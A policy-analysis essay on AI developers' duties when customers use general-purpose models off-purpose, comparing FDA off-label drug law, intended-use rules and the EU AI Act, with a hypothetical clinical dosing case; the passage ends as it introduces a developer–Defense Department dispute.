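# What an AI developer should do on learning that its model is used in ways it did not intend

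## Off-label use, and who supplies and uses an AI model

Companies that train general-purpose AI models sell them for a wide range of work, and customers find uses for them that the companies did not plan. Many of these uses are harmless and some are valuable, but others put people at risk, and a few are crimes. A company that learns of an unplanned use has to decide whether to leave it alone, warn somebody, change the product or cut the customer off. Lawmakers have so far given only partial guidance on this decision.

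Medicine has a much older version of this problem. Doctors regularly prescribe drugs for uses that no regulator has reviewed. US law generally allows this, but places separate duties on the manufacturer. AI has no exact equivalent of the doctor or the approved label, but the division of responsibility in medicine is a good place to start.

### Off-label use in medicine

Off-label use is the use of an approved medicine or device for a purpose, in a patient group or at a dose that its approved labelling does not cover. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a prescription drug together with its labelling, which sets out the conditions the drug treats, its doses and its warnings. *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"*, an FDA guide for patients, gives three examples of off-label use: giving a drug approved for one cancer to treat another,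 doubling the approved daily dose, and giving a drug as a liquid when it was approved as a capsule.

Gabapentin is labelled for epileptic seizures and the nerve pain that can follow shingles. Doctors also prescribe it for menopausal hot flushes, attention deficit disorder, bipolar disorder and nerve pain from diabetes, according to *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* (Bodie, 2021), a report for the US Congress. Such off-label prescribing is common. The estimates in the report range from 12% to 38% of the prescriptions that doctors write in their offices, and in cancer care more than half of drug use is off-label. Theaevidence for these uses varies. A 2006 study of office-based doctors found strong scientific support for only 27% of off-label prescriptions, while a 2018 study of cancer drugs classed 91% of the off-label uses it examined as well accepted.

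The division of labour here is instructive for AI. The FDA regulates the drug and the manufacturer, and each state regulates its clinicians. A doctor who thinks gabapentin will help a patient's hot flushes may prescribe it. Doctors need no permission for such prescriptions, except with a few specially restricted drugs. The manufacturer, by contrast, has to show that the drug is safe and effective for its intended uses, and usually needs the FDA's permission to change the labelling. It is also accountable for what it says, knows and supplies.

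Bodie cites two settlements that illustrate this. In 2018 AstraZeneca settled a complaint by the state of Texas that it had promoted Seroquel, an antipsychotic labelled for adults, for use in children. Doctors may prescribe an adult drug to a child, but Texas objected to the company's alleged efforts to bring about such prescriptions. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to plead guilty and pay $3 billion to resolve a case that included a failure to report safety data it held.

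Whether a use is permissible and what the supplier owes are separate questions, and that distinction carries over to AI fairly easily. The label is harder to carry over, because no regulator reviews a general-purpose model use by use before it goes on sale. The nearest equivalent is the developer's usage policy, its published rules on permitted and forbidden uses, which the developer can change at any time.

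### Who supplies a model, and who can see its use

The developer is the firm that trains an AI model and supplies it to others (EU law calls it the provider). A deployer is a business or public body that uses the model or builds it into a product or service. The user is the person who interacts with the model, directly or through a deployer's product. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) gives the example of Klarna, a payments company that runs an assistant for its customers on OpenAI's models. In this case, OpenAI is the developer, Klarna is the deployer, and the customer typing a question is the user.

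The number of organisations building on a model can grow very quickly. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models went from over 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. The maker of a model that does one job, such as reading X-rays, will generally know what its customers want it for and often works alongside them. Many final uses of a general-purpose model are hard or impossible to foresee, as *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out. The developer may well be able to see those uses once they happen, but how much it sees depends mostly on how the model reached the user.

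**The developer's own app.** The developer sees the most when people use its own app, because it runs the service, has the user's account and normally holds the conversation. For example, Anthropic already retains what people type into the consumer versions of its Claude apps and what the model answers, according to *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026). The developer can also reach the user directly, with an on-screen notice if needed.

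An application programming interface, or API, is a connection through which a deployer's software sends text to the model and receives its answers. By default, OpenAI logs this traffic to monitor for abuse and keeps the logs for up to 30 days. According to OpenAI's documentation for API customers, the logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of classifiers, which are programs that sort text automatically. Under an arrangement called zero data retention, OpenAI leaves some customers' content out of the logs. In exchange, those customers become responsible for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's rules. For most of its models, Anthropic does not retain the content of API conversations by default, but it may keep a conversation for up to two years if its automated systems flag it, according to its *API and data retention*.

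Even with full logs, a developer that offers its model through an API sees only text and a customer's account. It cannot see the screen where the answer appears or what the person reading it does next. OpenAI used to get some advance notice of uses because deployers had to register their applications. In November 2022 it dropped that requirement and began monitoring for violations instead, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026). A developer working this way will tend to discover an unintended use after the product is already running.

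How much data a developer should retain is disputed. Since June 2026 Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, arguing that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one gets through, and a system that deletes each request as soon as it has answered will miss the pattern. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI has been testing a way to find such patterns without keeping the data, in which the company receives only a narrow safety signal. Anthropic has since made concessions too. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a temporary exemption for eligible business customers and a planned system that can leave the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud. How much a developer can see therefore depends partly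 on its own decisions and partly on what its customers will accept.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud reseller, sells access to many developers' models through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores all traffic for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for up to 30 days and its own staff may review what the classifiers flag, but it does not pass the content on to Anthropic. AWS can also ask customers to explain their use, and suspend those that break the rules or fail to reply. Customers care a good deal about whether Anthropic can see their content. InfoQ (2026) reported in June 2026 that Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, had complained that giving Anthropic this access would destroy Bedrock's value as neutral ground. According to AWS's *Data retention*, the setting that would permit such sharing now remains only as a legacy option with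 no effect.

The developer can sometimes still access the records when a customer buys through a cloud company. Anthropic processes the data itself on Microsoft's Foundry and on a separate product called Claude Platform on AWS.

**Downloadable weights.** Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run the model without the developer's involvement. The developer ordinarily doesn't see the prompts, so if it learns of a use at all, it hears from an outside source, perhaps a researcher or a newspaper. It also has no user account to suspend. Williams and colleagues note that people who hold the weights can alter the model more deeply than API customers can, with less oversight from the developer.

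A drug manufacturer is in much the same position, since it does not sit in on the consultation. But an AI developer that runs its own app or API may have a record of the user's conversation with the model. This is probably the biggest practical difference between the two industries, and it makes questions about what a company knows much harder for AI firms.

### Three kinds of unintended use

An unintended use of an AI model is any use outside the purposes its developer states or designs for, whether harmless, risky or forbidden. This definition is broad, so it helps to divide unintended uses by their possible consequences.

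Some unintended uses are lawful and useful. Anthropic released Claude Code as a tool for programmers, but Fortune (2026) reported that people with no programming background were soon using it to book theatre tickets, file taxes and monitor tomato plants. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) presents a version of the tool for non-programmers and describes it as a response to customers who had begun using Claude Code for "almost everything else".

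Other uses are lawful but hazardous, and many of them involve health advice. In *API usage policy*, an anonymous post on OpenAI's developer forum, an app maker describes using the API to run an "expert longevity doctor" that answers from whatever medical literature the model was trained on. The app was becoming popular and its maker wanted to charge for it, but worried about OpenAI's rule against tailored medical advice without review by a qualified professional. An app like this may be legal, depending on where it operates and what it tells people, but it can still hurt someone who trusts a wrong answer.

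Developers set different limits on medical use. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* prohibit use for clinical practice or medical advice entirely. OpenAI allows tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence if a licensed professional is appropriately involved, and forbids automating high-stakes medical actions without human review. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* places extra requirements on high-risk uses but does not exclude any industry as such. A clinic could therefore breach one supplier's terms with a use that another supplier allows.

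Misuse is an unintended use that is unlawful or seriously harmful to others. One example is data extortion, in which a criminal uses a model to help break into an organisation's systems, copies its records and demands money not to publish them. Anthropic says it retains data to catch extortion campaigns and state-sponsored espionage, among other things.

No single rule suits all of these cases. If a developer had to shut down every unintended use, the tomato growers would lose their tool and Cowork would never have existed. The equivalent rule in medicine would end more than half of cancer prescribing. A rule that developers should leave customers alone would protect the extortionist. Requiring a warning in every case might work for the longevity app, but an extortionist already knows the use is harmful and would learn only that somebody had noticed. Williams and colleagues similarly consider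 the firms that modify models too numerous and varied for a single policy.

A developer also cannot automatically treat every breach of its usage policy as misuse, because forbidden uses vary in seriousness. OpenAI's policy, for example, forbids weapons development, but also academic dishonesty and real-money gambling. A developer that finds a breach should look more closely to determine how serious the use is.

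New evidence can also change how a use should be classified. Doctors commonly gave patients with behavioural problems newer antipsychotics, which the FDA had generally approved for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. The FDA now lists this use among accepted practices that later proved unsafe, ineffective or both. A developer may likewise have to reassess a use it once judged harmless.

### The dosing case

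Most of the hard cases are in the middle category, and an invented one can test the rules. A developer sells a general-purpose model through its API under a usage policy that excludes drug dosing. A firm that makes software for clinics accepts the policy but builds a dosing feature anyway. A nurse or doctor enters a patient's details and the name of a drug, and the model proposes a dose. The developer keeps ordinary monitoring logs. An automated check flags the firm's traffic, and when an employee of the developer opens the log, the prompts leave no real doubt about what the feature does. Nobody has reported an injury.

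The clinic-software firm is the deployer and the clinic's staff are the users. The patient bears the risk but is neither deployer nor user. In off-label prescribing, one licensed person chooses the use, examines the patient and is responsible for the result. Here, a software company chose the use, and a clinician may or may not check the model's output. The log records the doses the model proposed but not what anyone did with them, so it can't show whether a clinician checked them.

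The developer knows as much as it does largely because of how the firm got access to the model. If the firm had bought access through Bedrock, AWS would hold the log. Under zero data retention, there might have been no log. If the firm had downloaded an open-weight model, the developer would probably never have heard of the feature.

The developer's obligations now depend on several questions that the facts alone don't answer. What was the model intended for, and is one line in a usage policy enough to settle that? Did the developer encourage the use of the model for dosing, in its advertising or on a sales call, or did it only continue to supply a customer that had chosen that use independently? What did the developer know, and did it know this when its servers stored the log, when the classifier flagged the log, or only when somebody read it? Once the developer knew, what did it have to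 do, and for whom?

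## How the law decides what a product is intended for

In the United States, a supplier cannot settle what its product is for by declaring it. The FDA regulates an article as a drug or medical device if the seller intends it for that kind of use, and it infers that intent from evidence. The same approach applies in other areas of law. When the FDA published its current rule on intended use in the Federal Register (2021), it quoted the example of a glass pipe, which is illegal drug paraphernalia only if somebody intends it for use with drugs.

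Section 801.4 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), contains the test for devices, and section 201.128 contains a nearly identical one for drugs. Intended use means the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. A regulator or court can infer that intent from the firm's statements, the product's design or composition, or the circumstances in which the firm distributes it. "Objective" means that the seller's private thoughts don't determine the intended use. One trial judge told the jury to ask what a reasonable person would conclude the seller intended, given all the relevant information.

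Statements include advertisements, sales talk and hints. The FDA's *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses"* (2020), the proposal that led to the current rule, gives "Shroomz" and "e-Cialis" as product names that imply a use. The agency has also looked at what firms tell their own sales staff.

A product's design can contradict what its maker says it is for. If a company says its stent is for one purpose but makes it in a size that suits another, the size is evidence of the other purpose. The FDA also gives the example of a device with a software function that the maker has locked. The FDA may not review that function when it clears the rest of the device, but the maker must get any clearance the function needs before unlocking it.

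In a 1992 case about surgeons' gloves, the court relied on circumstantial evidence to find that the gloves were medical devices, although the manufacturer said it did not intend them for medical procedures. Its only customer, the US government, bought gloves solely for medical use, and the manufacturer stored them with a type of cornstarch specific to medical gloves. Intended use is much harder to determine for a general-purpose model with thousands of client organisations, because its customer list doesn't point to any one use.

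### What a disclaimer is worth

On 9 June 2001, an undercover police officer bought balloons of nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, in the car park at a rock concert in Washington. Prosecutors charged the sellers with distributing misbranded prescription drugs. The sellers argued that the gas could not count as a drug because they had not labelled the balloons or made any claims about them. Chief Judge Hogan rejected this argument in a 2001 *Memorandum Opinion*. According to the government, buyers could learn everything they needed to know from the setting, and the lack of a label might even strengthen the case against the sellers. Hogan's ruling reinstated charges that a magistrate had dismissed, but did not convict anyone.

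Balarama's Enterprises, a California company, sold "incense" that it advertised as "Not for drug use". But its general manager had admitted to an FDA inspector that the firm sold cocaine substitutes, and the products had names that suggested cocaine. An employee arrested for possessing cocaine had about 2,000 leaflets headed "Cocaine" that offered a synthetic version at 25% off the street price. Judge Choy (1985), in *United States v. Storage Spaces Designated Nos. "8" and "49"*, wrote that the court could not treat the disclaimer as decisive, because sellers must not use "self-serving labels" to hide what they really intend. The court was ruling on whether the FDA's search warrants were valid, not on anyone's guilt. According to the Justice Department's brief, *NESCCO, Inc., and Balarama's Enterprises, Inc., Petitioners v. United States of America* (1986), no criminal charges were pending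 when the dispute reached the Supreme Court.

Other sellers have gone to prison despite their disclaimers. In *United States v. James Robert Carlson*, Judge Murphy (2016) upheld the convictions of a shop owner in Duluth, Minnesota, and two of his workers. They sold synthetic drugs marked "not for human consumption", and the staff knew that customers bought them to consume. The owner was sentenced to 210 months in prison for these and other drug and money-laundering offences. According to the FDA, an Arizona dealer who marked nitrous oxide "For Food Use Only" but also stocked "punching bag" balloons was sentenced to 15 months.

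These cases are fairly easy because all of the sellers more or less hinted to customers that the product's stated use was not the real one. A developer that sincerely forbids drug dosing in its usage policy is in a much better position. But it would undermine that policy if it pitched the model to hospitals as a dosing assistant, or told its sales staff to stop asking clinics what they were building. A court would ask whether the rest of the company's conduct matched the policy.

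### What the FDA makes of a firm's knowledge

The developer in the dosing case has only found out what its customer is doing. For decades, the FDA's regulations contained a sentence that seemed to make such knowledge enough to establish an intended use.

*The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* (Shapiro, 2021) quotes the sentence in full. It required a manufacturer to provide adequate labelling for a use other than the one it offered its device for if it knew, or knew facts that would put it on notice, that buyers would use the device that way. The drug regulation had a matching sentence.

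Manufacturers pointed out that, read literally, the rule could make ordinary sales of a drug unlawful because doctors lawfully prescribe it for an unapproved use. The maker of gabapentin, for example, presumably knows that doctors prescribe it for hot flushes, so it would have to add instructions for that use to the label. Legally, that addition would make gabapentin a new drug, which the company could not sell until the FDA approved a further application.

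The FDA maintained that it did not apply the sentence this way, and its *Clarification of When Products Made or Derived From Tobacco Are Regulated* (2015) proposed deleting it. The final rule of January 2017, under the same title, instead rewrote the sentence to require new labelling if "the totality of the evidence" showed that the manufacturer objectively intended the other use. Industry groups petitioned against the rule the following month, arguing that it set a new legal standard without fair notice. The FDA postponed the rule several times, including indefinitely in March 2018. It never took effect, and the old sentence remained in force throughout.

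The FDA proposed a new version in September 2020 and issued the present rule in August 2021, effective that September. The rule deleted the knowledge sentence and added a proviso that a firm is not regarded as intending an unapproved new use of an approved product "based solely on" its knowledge that health care providers are prescribing or using the product that way.

The main dispute was over the word "solely." One commenter asked the FDA to strike it because it implies that a company's knowledge of off-label use can still count alongside other evidence. Another wanted that knowledge to count only where the off-label use was widespread and the company's own promotion was a primary reason for it. The FDA refused both requests and kept knowledge as relevant evidence. It added that intended use can be established without any direct promotion.

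Lawyers for industry disagree about how much this matters. The law firm Sidley complained in *Four Ways FDA's New Intended Use Regulations Affect Drug and Medical Device Companies* (2021) that the rule had replaced a test based mainly on claims with a "potentially standardless" one based on relevance. Shapiro, who had also wanted the word "solely" removed, thought the FDA was unlikely to bring a case based on knowledge of lawful off-label use unless there was also significant unlawful promotion. The Washington Legal Foundation, in *The FDA's Intended Use Regulations Should Not Restrict Actions to Meet Market Demand for Off-Label Use* (2022), read the FDA's comments as treating sales and distribution data like other knowledge, so that such data could not establish intent alone. Sidley is right that the text gives firms little certainty, but Shapiro's prediction seems a reasonable guide to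 how the FDA will treat approved products.

The FDA's explanation of how it treats safety warnings is especially useful for AI. If a company sends doctors specific warnings to reduce the risks of an unapproved use, the FDA does not treat them as evidence that the company intends that use. The opposite rule would have penalized companies for giving such warnings.

### Whether a chatbot can rely on the 2021 rule

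The proviso covers approved drugs, and devices that the FDA has approved, cleared or otherwise allowed onto the market. In a footnote to the Federal Register notice, the agency says its position does not extend to products that no one may yet lawfully market for any medical use. Its definitions also exclude foods, cosmetics and dietary supplements. Nor does the proviso cover a general chatbot that has never gone through FDA review.

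The proviso also concerns use by health care providers, meaning people a state has licensed or authorised to use medical products professionally. This includes the nurse or doctor in the dosing case, but not the clinic-software firm, which chose the use and built the feature, or a member of the public asking a "longevity doctor" app about supplements.

So the developer cannot use the proviso, and what it knows may count against it without that limit. To establish that a chatbot is a medical device, the FDA would still have to show the developer's own objective intent. In the concert case, Hogan relied on an earlier appeal ruling about cigarettes, which held that evidence of what consumers want from a product matters only if it is strong enough to support an inference about what the vendor intends. It is very hard to believe that Balarama's expected people to buy its products for the smell,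 but a developer whose model also writes emails and computer code can plausibly explain its business without reference to dosing.

That defence gets weaker as the supply becomes more specific to one use. The FDA cites a man who imported dextromethorphan, an ingredient with a legitimate use as a cough suppressant, and distributed it for recreational use. Five customers died in four months, and he continued supplying it after learning of the first deaths. An AI developer that built a special version of its model for one dosing company would similarly find it harder to defend itself by pointing to the model's general uses, such as writing emails and code.

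Congress has separately excluded some clinical software from the definition of a device. The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support software, revised in January 2026, explains the conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must use medical information to support a health care professional's decisions. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. In the revision, the FDA relaxed its approach to software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

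The dosing feature might meet these conditions if it displayed the patient data, the dosing guideline and the calculation. A language model that gave only a number probably would not meet them. A fluent explanation would help only if the clinician could check it. The exclusion does not cover recommendations to patients, so the longevity app could not use it.

The FDA's guidance on general wellness products, also revised in January 2026, is even less help with dosing. It covers low-risk products for things like sleep, fitness and stress, so it could apply to a chatbot that suggests an earlier bedtime but not to one that suggests how much of a prescription drug to take. Both guidances depend on what the software is intended to do, so a developer cannot use them to avoid the question of intent.

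### Intended purpose in the EU

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act gives more weight to the supplier's own words. Article 3 defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, promotional and sales material, and technical documentation. The definition does not refer generally to the circumstances of sale, so a provider in Europe can define its system's purpose with more certainty than an American supplier can. But sales statements also count, so the provider cannot exclude a use in the small print while its sales staff offer that use to customers.

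Article 3 separately defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Despite the word "misuse", nobody has to do anything wrong. For example, a tired nurse might enter a child's details into a tool for adults. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to assess and manage the risks of such use.

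This duty applies only to high-risk systems, so it generally doesn't cover an ordinary chatbot. Developers of the most capable models have separate duties to assess systemic risks. A dosing tool would probably be high-risk under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, because EU law on medical devices generally requires an outside body to assess software that informs treatment decisions, and the Act builds on that requirement.

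Under Article 25, a distributor, deployer or other third party that makes an ordinary system high-risk by changing its intended purpose becomes the system's provider and takes on the provider's obligations. The article expressly includes general-purpose systems. The original provider is no longer the provider of that particular system, but normally has to cooperate with the new one, supply the necessary information and give reasonable technical access.

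If the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one, it does not have to hand over the documentation. However, the exception sets aside the whole paragraph of the law, including the sentence that releases the original provider from its role. Read literally, this would leave a company that prohibited high-risk use as the provider of a system that someone else had changed for that use. The legislators probably did not intend this, since the exception goes on to mention only documentation.

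Even on the sensible reading, a deployer that ignores the exclusion may lack technical information it needs to make the product safe. The developer has then protected itself, but the patient is worse off than if the two companies had cooperated.

Under a similar rule in the US regulations, a packer, distributor or seller that intends a product for a different use from the one its supplier intended must provide adequate labelling for the new use. In the dosing case, that duty would fall on the clinic-software firm. But the rule does not release the original supplier, whose legal position still depends on its own objective intent. An exclusion is one piece of evidence about that intent, whereas under Article 25 it has a defined legal effect.

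The clinic-software firm might be a provider even without Article 25. It built its own system around a model it had bought access to, so it would ordinarily be the provider of that system from the start. Article 25 would matter more if the firm had taken a finished chatbot and offered it to clinics for dosing.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models address the related question of when a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version. The rough threshold is a modification that uses a third of the computing power used to train the original. Writing new instructions for a model, or lightly retraining it, would use far less. Under the guidelines, a developer can also clearly exclude the EU market. If another company then builds the model into a product for that market, that company becomes the model's provider.

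The Act's obligations for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 25 belongs to the high-risk rules, which the 2024 text scheduled for 2 August 2026, or 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed moving these dates to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and August 2028 for regulated products. Companies with listed uses need to check the amended text for their deadline. The high-risk rules do not yet apply to a dosing tool that is a medical device, under either the original or the proposed timetable.

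### Whether a usage policy works like a label

A drug label lists the uses that regulators have reviewed, whereas a usage policy mostly lists what customers must not do, so they assume that the rest is allowed. Using a coding tool to monitor tomato plants may be unintended, but it doesn't breach such a policy.

More importantly, a doctor can tell from a label that somebody has checked the evidence. Gabapentin's label covers seizures but not hot flushes because that is where the FDA's review stopped. The restrictions in a usage policy aren't based on such a review. They may reflect evidence about safety, but they may equally reflect legal caution or a wish to avoid bad publicity. The policy also lacks a label's practical information. A clinic that reads "no drug dosing" doesn't learn how often the model gets doses wrong, or with which drugs.

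The EU has made the acceptable use policy slightly more like a label. Developers of general-purpose models must give companies that build on them documentation that includes the model's intended tasks and the applicable acceptable use policies, though many open-weight models are exempt. This should make it harder for a deployer to claim it did not know about an exclusion. However, no authority approves the policy before the model goes on sale.

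Under the US test, a developer's general claim that its model can do almost anything is weak evidence that it intends a particular medical use, such as dosing. But generality is not a complete defence. In 1963 a court held that honey was a drug because its seller had promoted it as a panacea for various diseases. A developer that advertised its model for any medical question would be closer to the honey seller than one that advertised it for any office task.

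Design evidence could cause developers more trouble. Suppose two developers have the same exclusion in their policies, but one trains its model to refuse dosing requests while the other tunes its model on dosing problems and publishes the scores. The refusals resemble the FDA's locked function and support the exclusion, while the tuning and published scores contradict it. Safety testing should not count in the same way, because a developer that measures dosing errors to warn people or block requests is doing something much closer to sending doctors a safety warning.

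On the facts so far, the exclusion probably holds in the dosing case. The developer did not advertise dosing or build for it, and the clinic-software firm chose that use in breach of its agreement. The developer's main problem is the log. The 2021 proviso does not protect the developer, so a regulator could use the developer's knowledge as evidence of intent, and that evidence would be stronger if the developer kept supplying the firm on the same terms.

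## Why users may depart from the supplier's stated purpose

The clinic-software firm broke its agreement when it built the dosing feature, but the breach alone doesn't make the feature a bad idea. Doctors lawfully depart from drug labels every day, and the reasons for letting them do so might also apply to people who use AI models in unplanned ways. How well those reasons apply depends heavily on who the user is.

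### The legal basis in medicine

Congress has protected health care practitioners' freedom to use medical devices for purposes the manufacturer did not state. Under section 396 of title 21 of the U.S. Code, *Practice of medicine* (2024), nothing in the food and drug law limits a practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer a legally marketed device for any condition, within a legitimate relationship with the patient. The section leaves in place any existing prohibition on promoting unapproved uses, so manufacturers are still bound by those rules.

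Section 396 does not mention drugs, so doctors' freedom to prescribe them off-label comes from the general design of the law, which regulates what companies sell, and from the FDA's policy of not interfering with professional judgement. In 1972 the FDA stated that a doctor may lawfully vary the dose or other conditions in the package insert without informing the agency.

The Supreme Court endorsed this approach in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001). The FDA had twice refused to clear bone screws and plates for use in the spine. With help from Buckman, a consultancy, the manufacturer then got them cleared for the long bones of the arms and legs, and surgeons used the screws in spines anyway. Patients who said the screws had injured them sued Buckman for misleading the FDA about the real purpose. The Court rejected their claims because punishing fraud on the FDA is the FDA's job.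 Chief Justice Rehnquist called off-label use an "accepted and necessary corollary" of regulating devices without directly interfering in medicine. He also worried that such lawsuits would discourage companies from seeking clearance for devices with useful off-label uses.

Congress has narrowed this freedom. The FDA once banned electrical stimulation devices for treating self-injury and aggression, while leaving them legal for other purposes. A Massachusetts centre that used the devices challenged the ban, along with patients' parents and guardians, and in 2021 the U.S. Court of Appeals held that the FDA could not ban an otherwise legal device for one particular use. The FDA had argued that section 396 did not apply because a banned device is by definition not legally marketed, according to the Food and Drug Law Institute's commentary *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center v. U.S. Food and Drug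 Administration* (2022). In December 2022, Congress amended the U.S. Code so that the FDA can ban a device for one use, and section 396 no longer protects that use.

Human growth hormone is a stricter exception. Distributing it for a human use that the FDA has not authorised is a crime, even on a doctor's order. Vets may use many drugs off-label under certain conditions, but the FDA forbids them to give some drugs to animals raised for food, including chloramphenicol, an antibiotic that can cause a fatal blood disorder in people. That rule protects people who eat the meat but have no say in how the animal is treated. It is probably the most relevant exception for AI, because many unintended uses of a model also put outsiders at risk.

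Like the FDA's 2021 proviso, section 396 does not protect someone who asks a chatbot about supplements, but that person hardly needs an exemption, since no general law forbids asking a computer a medical question. A contract is a more likely obstacle. Doctors who prescribe gabapentin have no contract with its manufacturer, but API customers accept the developer's usage policy and can breach it with a legal use. The case for letting AI users depart from the stated purpose therefore has to rest mostly on its merits rather than on these legal provisions.

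### Testing the argument for the freedom

The argument for off-label prescribing is that doctors know their own patients, approval lags behind the evidence, some patients have no approved option, and a ban would cause more harm than it prevented.

A doctor knows the patient's kidney function, other drugs and past reactions, while the FDA reviewed results from a trial population. With AI, the relevant knowledge is more scattered, because the clinic-software firm knows what its clinics need but the developer is more likely to know how often the model misplaces a decimal point. Users' knowledge of their own situation is a good reason to let them choose their goals, but a weaker reason to trust their judgement of the model's reliability, especially where they can't check the result. Somebody who uses a coding tool to monitor tomato plants can look at the plants, but a patient who gets a wrong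 dose may find out only by becoming ill.

Drug labels clearly lag behind the evidence. To add a use, a manufacturer has to pay for trials and apply to change the label, and it has little reason to do so once cheap generic copies are on sale. A label can therefore omit a well-supported use for decades. But it will also omit uses that nobody has studied and uses that don't work.

Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006) tried to measure how common each was. Using a 2001 survey of what US office-based doctors prescribed and for which diagnoses, they compared each use of 160 common drugs with the FDA labelling and the scientific literature. About 21% of use was off-label, or roughly 150 million prescriptions or other mentions of a drug that year. For gabapentin the share was 83%. The 27% of off-label use mentioned earlier as having strong scientific support comes from this study, and the other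 73% had little or no support.

The much higher share of well-accepted off-label uses in cancer care comes from a later study that used a different standard, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But some of the gap is probably because cancer specialists have published guidelines and reference works that assess off-label uses. Letting doctors prescribe off-label seems to work better where someone collects evidence on those uses.

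An AI developer has less excuse than a drug maker for letting its usage policy lag behind the evidence, because it can revise the policy in an afternoon. But evidence about AI also goes out of date faster. Gabapentin is the same molecule it was in 2001, while AI models can change enough in a year that a clinic that carefully tested last year's model may not know much about this year's.

Some patients have no approved option, often because companies rarely run trials in children, pregnant women or people with rare diseases. Their realistic alternative to an off-label drug may be no treatment. The AI equivalent might be a hospital whose only image-reading tool is labelled for adults, or a person who cannot get a doctor's appointment for weeks. Lack of alternatives is a good reason to accept more risk, although it does not make the tool more accurate.

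The best evidence on the downsides of a ban comes from Eguale and colleagues (2016), who followed 46,021 adults in primary care clinics in Quebec. Doctors there used an electronic system to record the reason for each prescription and the outcome of the treatment. The patients received 151,305 new prescriptions between 2005 and 2009, about 12% of them off-label. The table shows how often patients had an adverse drug event.

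| Type of use | Adverse events per 10,000 patient-months | Adjusted risk relative to on-label use |
|---|---|---|
| On-label | 12.5 | 1.00 |
| Off-label with strong evidence | 13.2 | 1.10 (0.88 to 1.38) |
| Off-label without strong evidence | 21.7 | 1.54 (1.37 to 1.72) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Off-label use supported by good evidence was not detectably riskier than on-label use. Off-label use without good evidence was about 54% riskier than on-label use. The unadjusted difference was roughly one extra adverse event for every 1,100 months of treatment. About four fifths of the off-label prescriptions lacked good evidence.

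The study counted harms but not benefits, so it cannot establish that a ban would do more harm than good. It was also observational, and doctors may turn to off-label drugs for patients who are already doing badly. But it is decent evidence against banning uses simply because they are off-label. A ban on all off-label use would have removed treatments about as safe as the approved ones, while a rule against uses without good evidence would have covered the uses behind most of the extra harm. An AI developer assessing an unplanned use should likewise care more about whether there is good evidence that the model can do the job than about whether its policy mentions the use.

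### The missing professional

A doctor who prescribes off-label can lose their licence, can be sued for negligence, and will often see the patient again. Another provision of the U.S. Code makes use of this accountability. It lets the FDA require a licensed practitioner's authorisation for the use of a potentially harmful device if the agency cannot otherwise be reasonably sure that the device is safe and effective. Often, nobody with similar accountability stands between a chatbot and its user.

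Medical imaging software is a halfway case, because it is AI but usually reaches patients through professionals. The FDA regulates it as a device, and its label covers a specific clinical task and population. Whitney and colleagues reviewed three models of ethical responsibility for off-label use of these tools. They think such use can be medically and ethically problematic, but that banning it entirely would sacrifice benefits. They favour forward-looking collective responsibility, in which developers, healthcare organisations, clinicians and patients or their representatives work out in advance how to use a tool safely.

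This is a sensible proposal for a hospital. Suppose a radiology department wants to try an adult fracture-detection tool on teenagers. It can test the tool on old scans whose diagnoses it already knows, have a radiologist read every new image as well, and stop if the results are poor. It can also ask the developer what data the tool was trained on. The participants Whitney describes all exist and can talk to each other. The main danger is that each of them assumes someone else has checked the tool.

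The clinic-software firm is in a weaker position. It has no medical licence or patients, but its customers do, so a professional may still stand between the model and the patient. That professional might not know to be careful, though. A doctor can check a drug's label, but a nurse using the dosing feature sees the software firm's screen and can't tell that the model's developer excluded dosing unless the firm says so. The nurse could check the dose as a prescriber would only if the firm disclosed the exclusion, showed how the model reached the dose and left time for the check. Otherwise, the firm is relying on the clinician to be accountable for the dose without providing the information needed to judge it.

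Members of the public often use the model without an intermediary. In one respect their claim to freedom is stronger than the doctor's, because adults who ask about their own health are mostly risking their own health. They may also have good reasons for not asking a doctor, such as cost or embarrassment. But they are usually the least able to spot a wrong answer, and the argument from personal choice fails when a parent asks about a child's dose.

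Licensed doctors wrote all the poorly supported prescriptions that Radley and Eguale counted, so a licence does not guarantee good judgement. Some uses, such as booking theatre tickets, need no professional supervision, so the lack of a licence should not count against them. A professional intermediary matters when a mistake would be serious and the user couldn't easily catch it. Drug dosing meets both conditions, so of the three users only the hospital can apply the medical argument largely unchanged.

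### When the supplier forbids a lawful use

The opposite problem arises when a developer refuses to allow a legal use that a customer wants. The most prominent example is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

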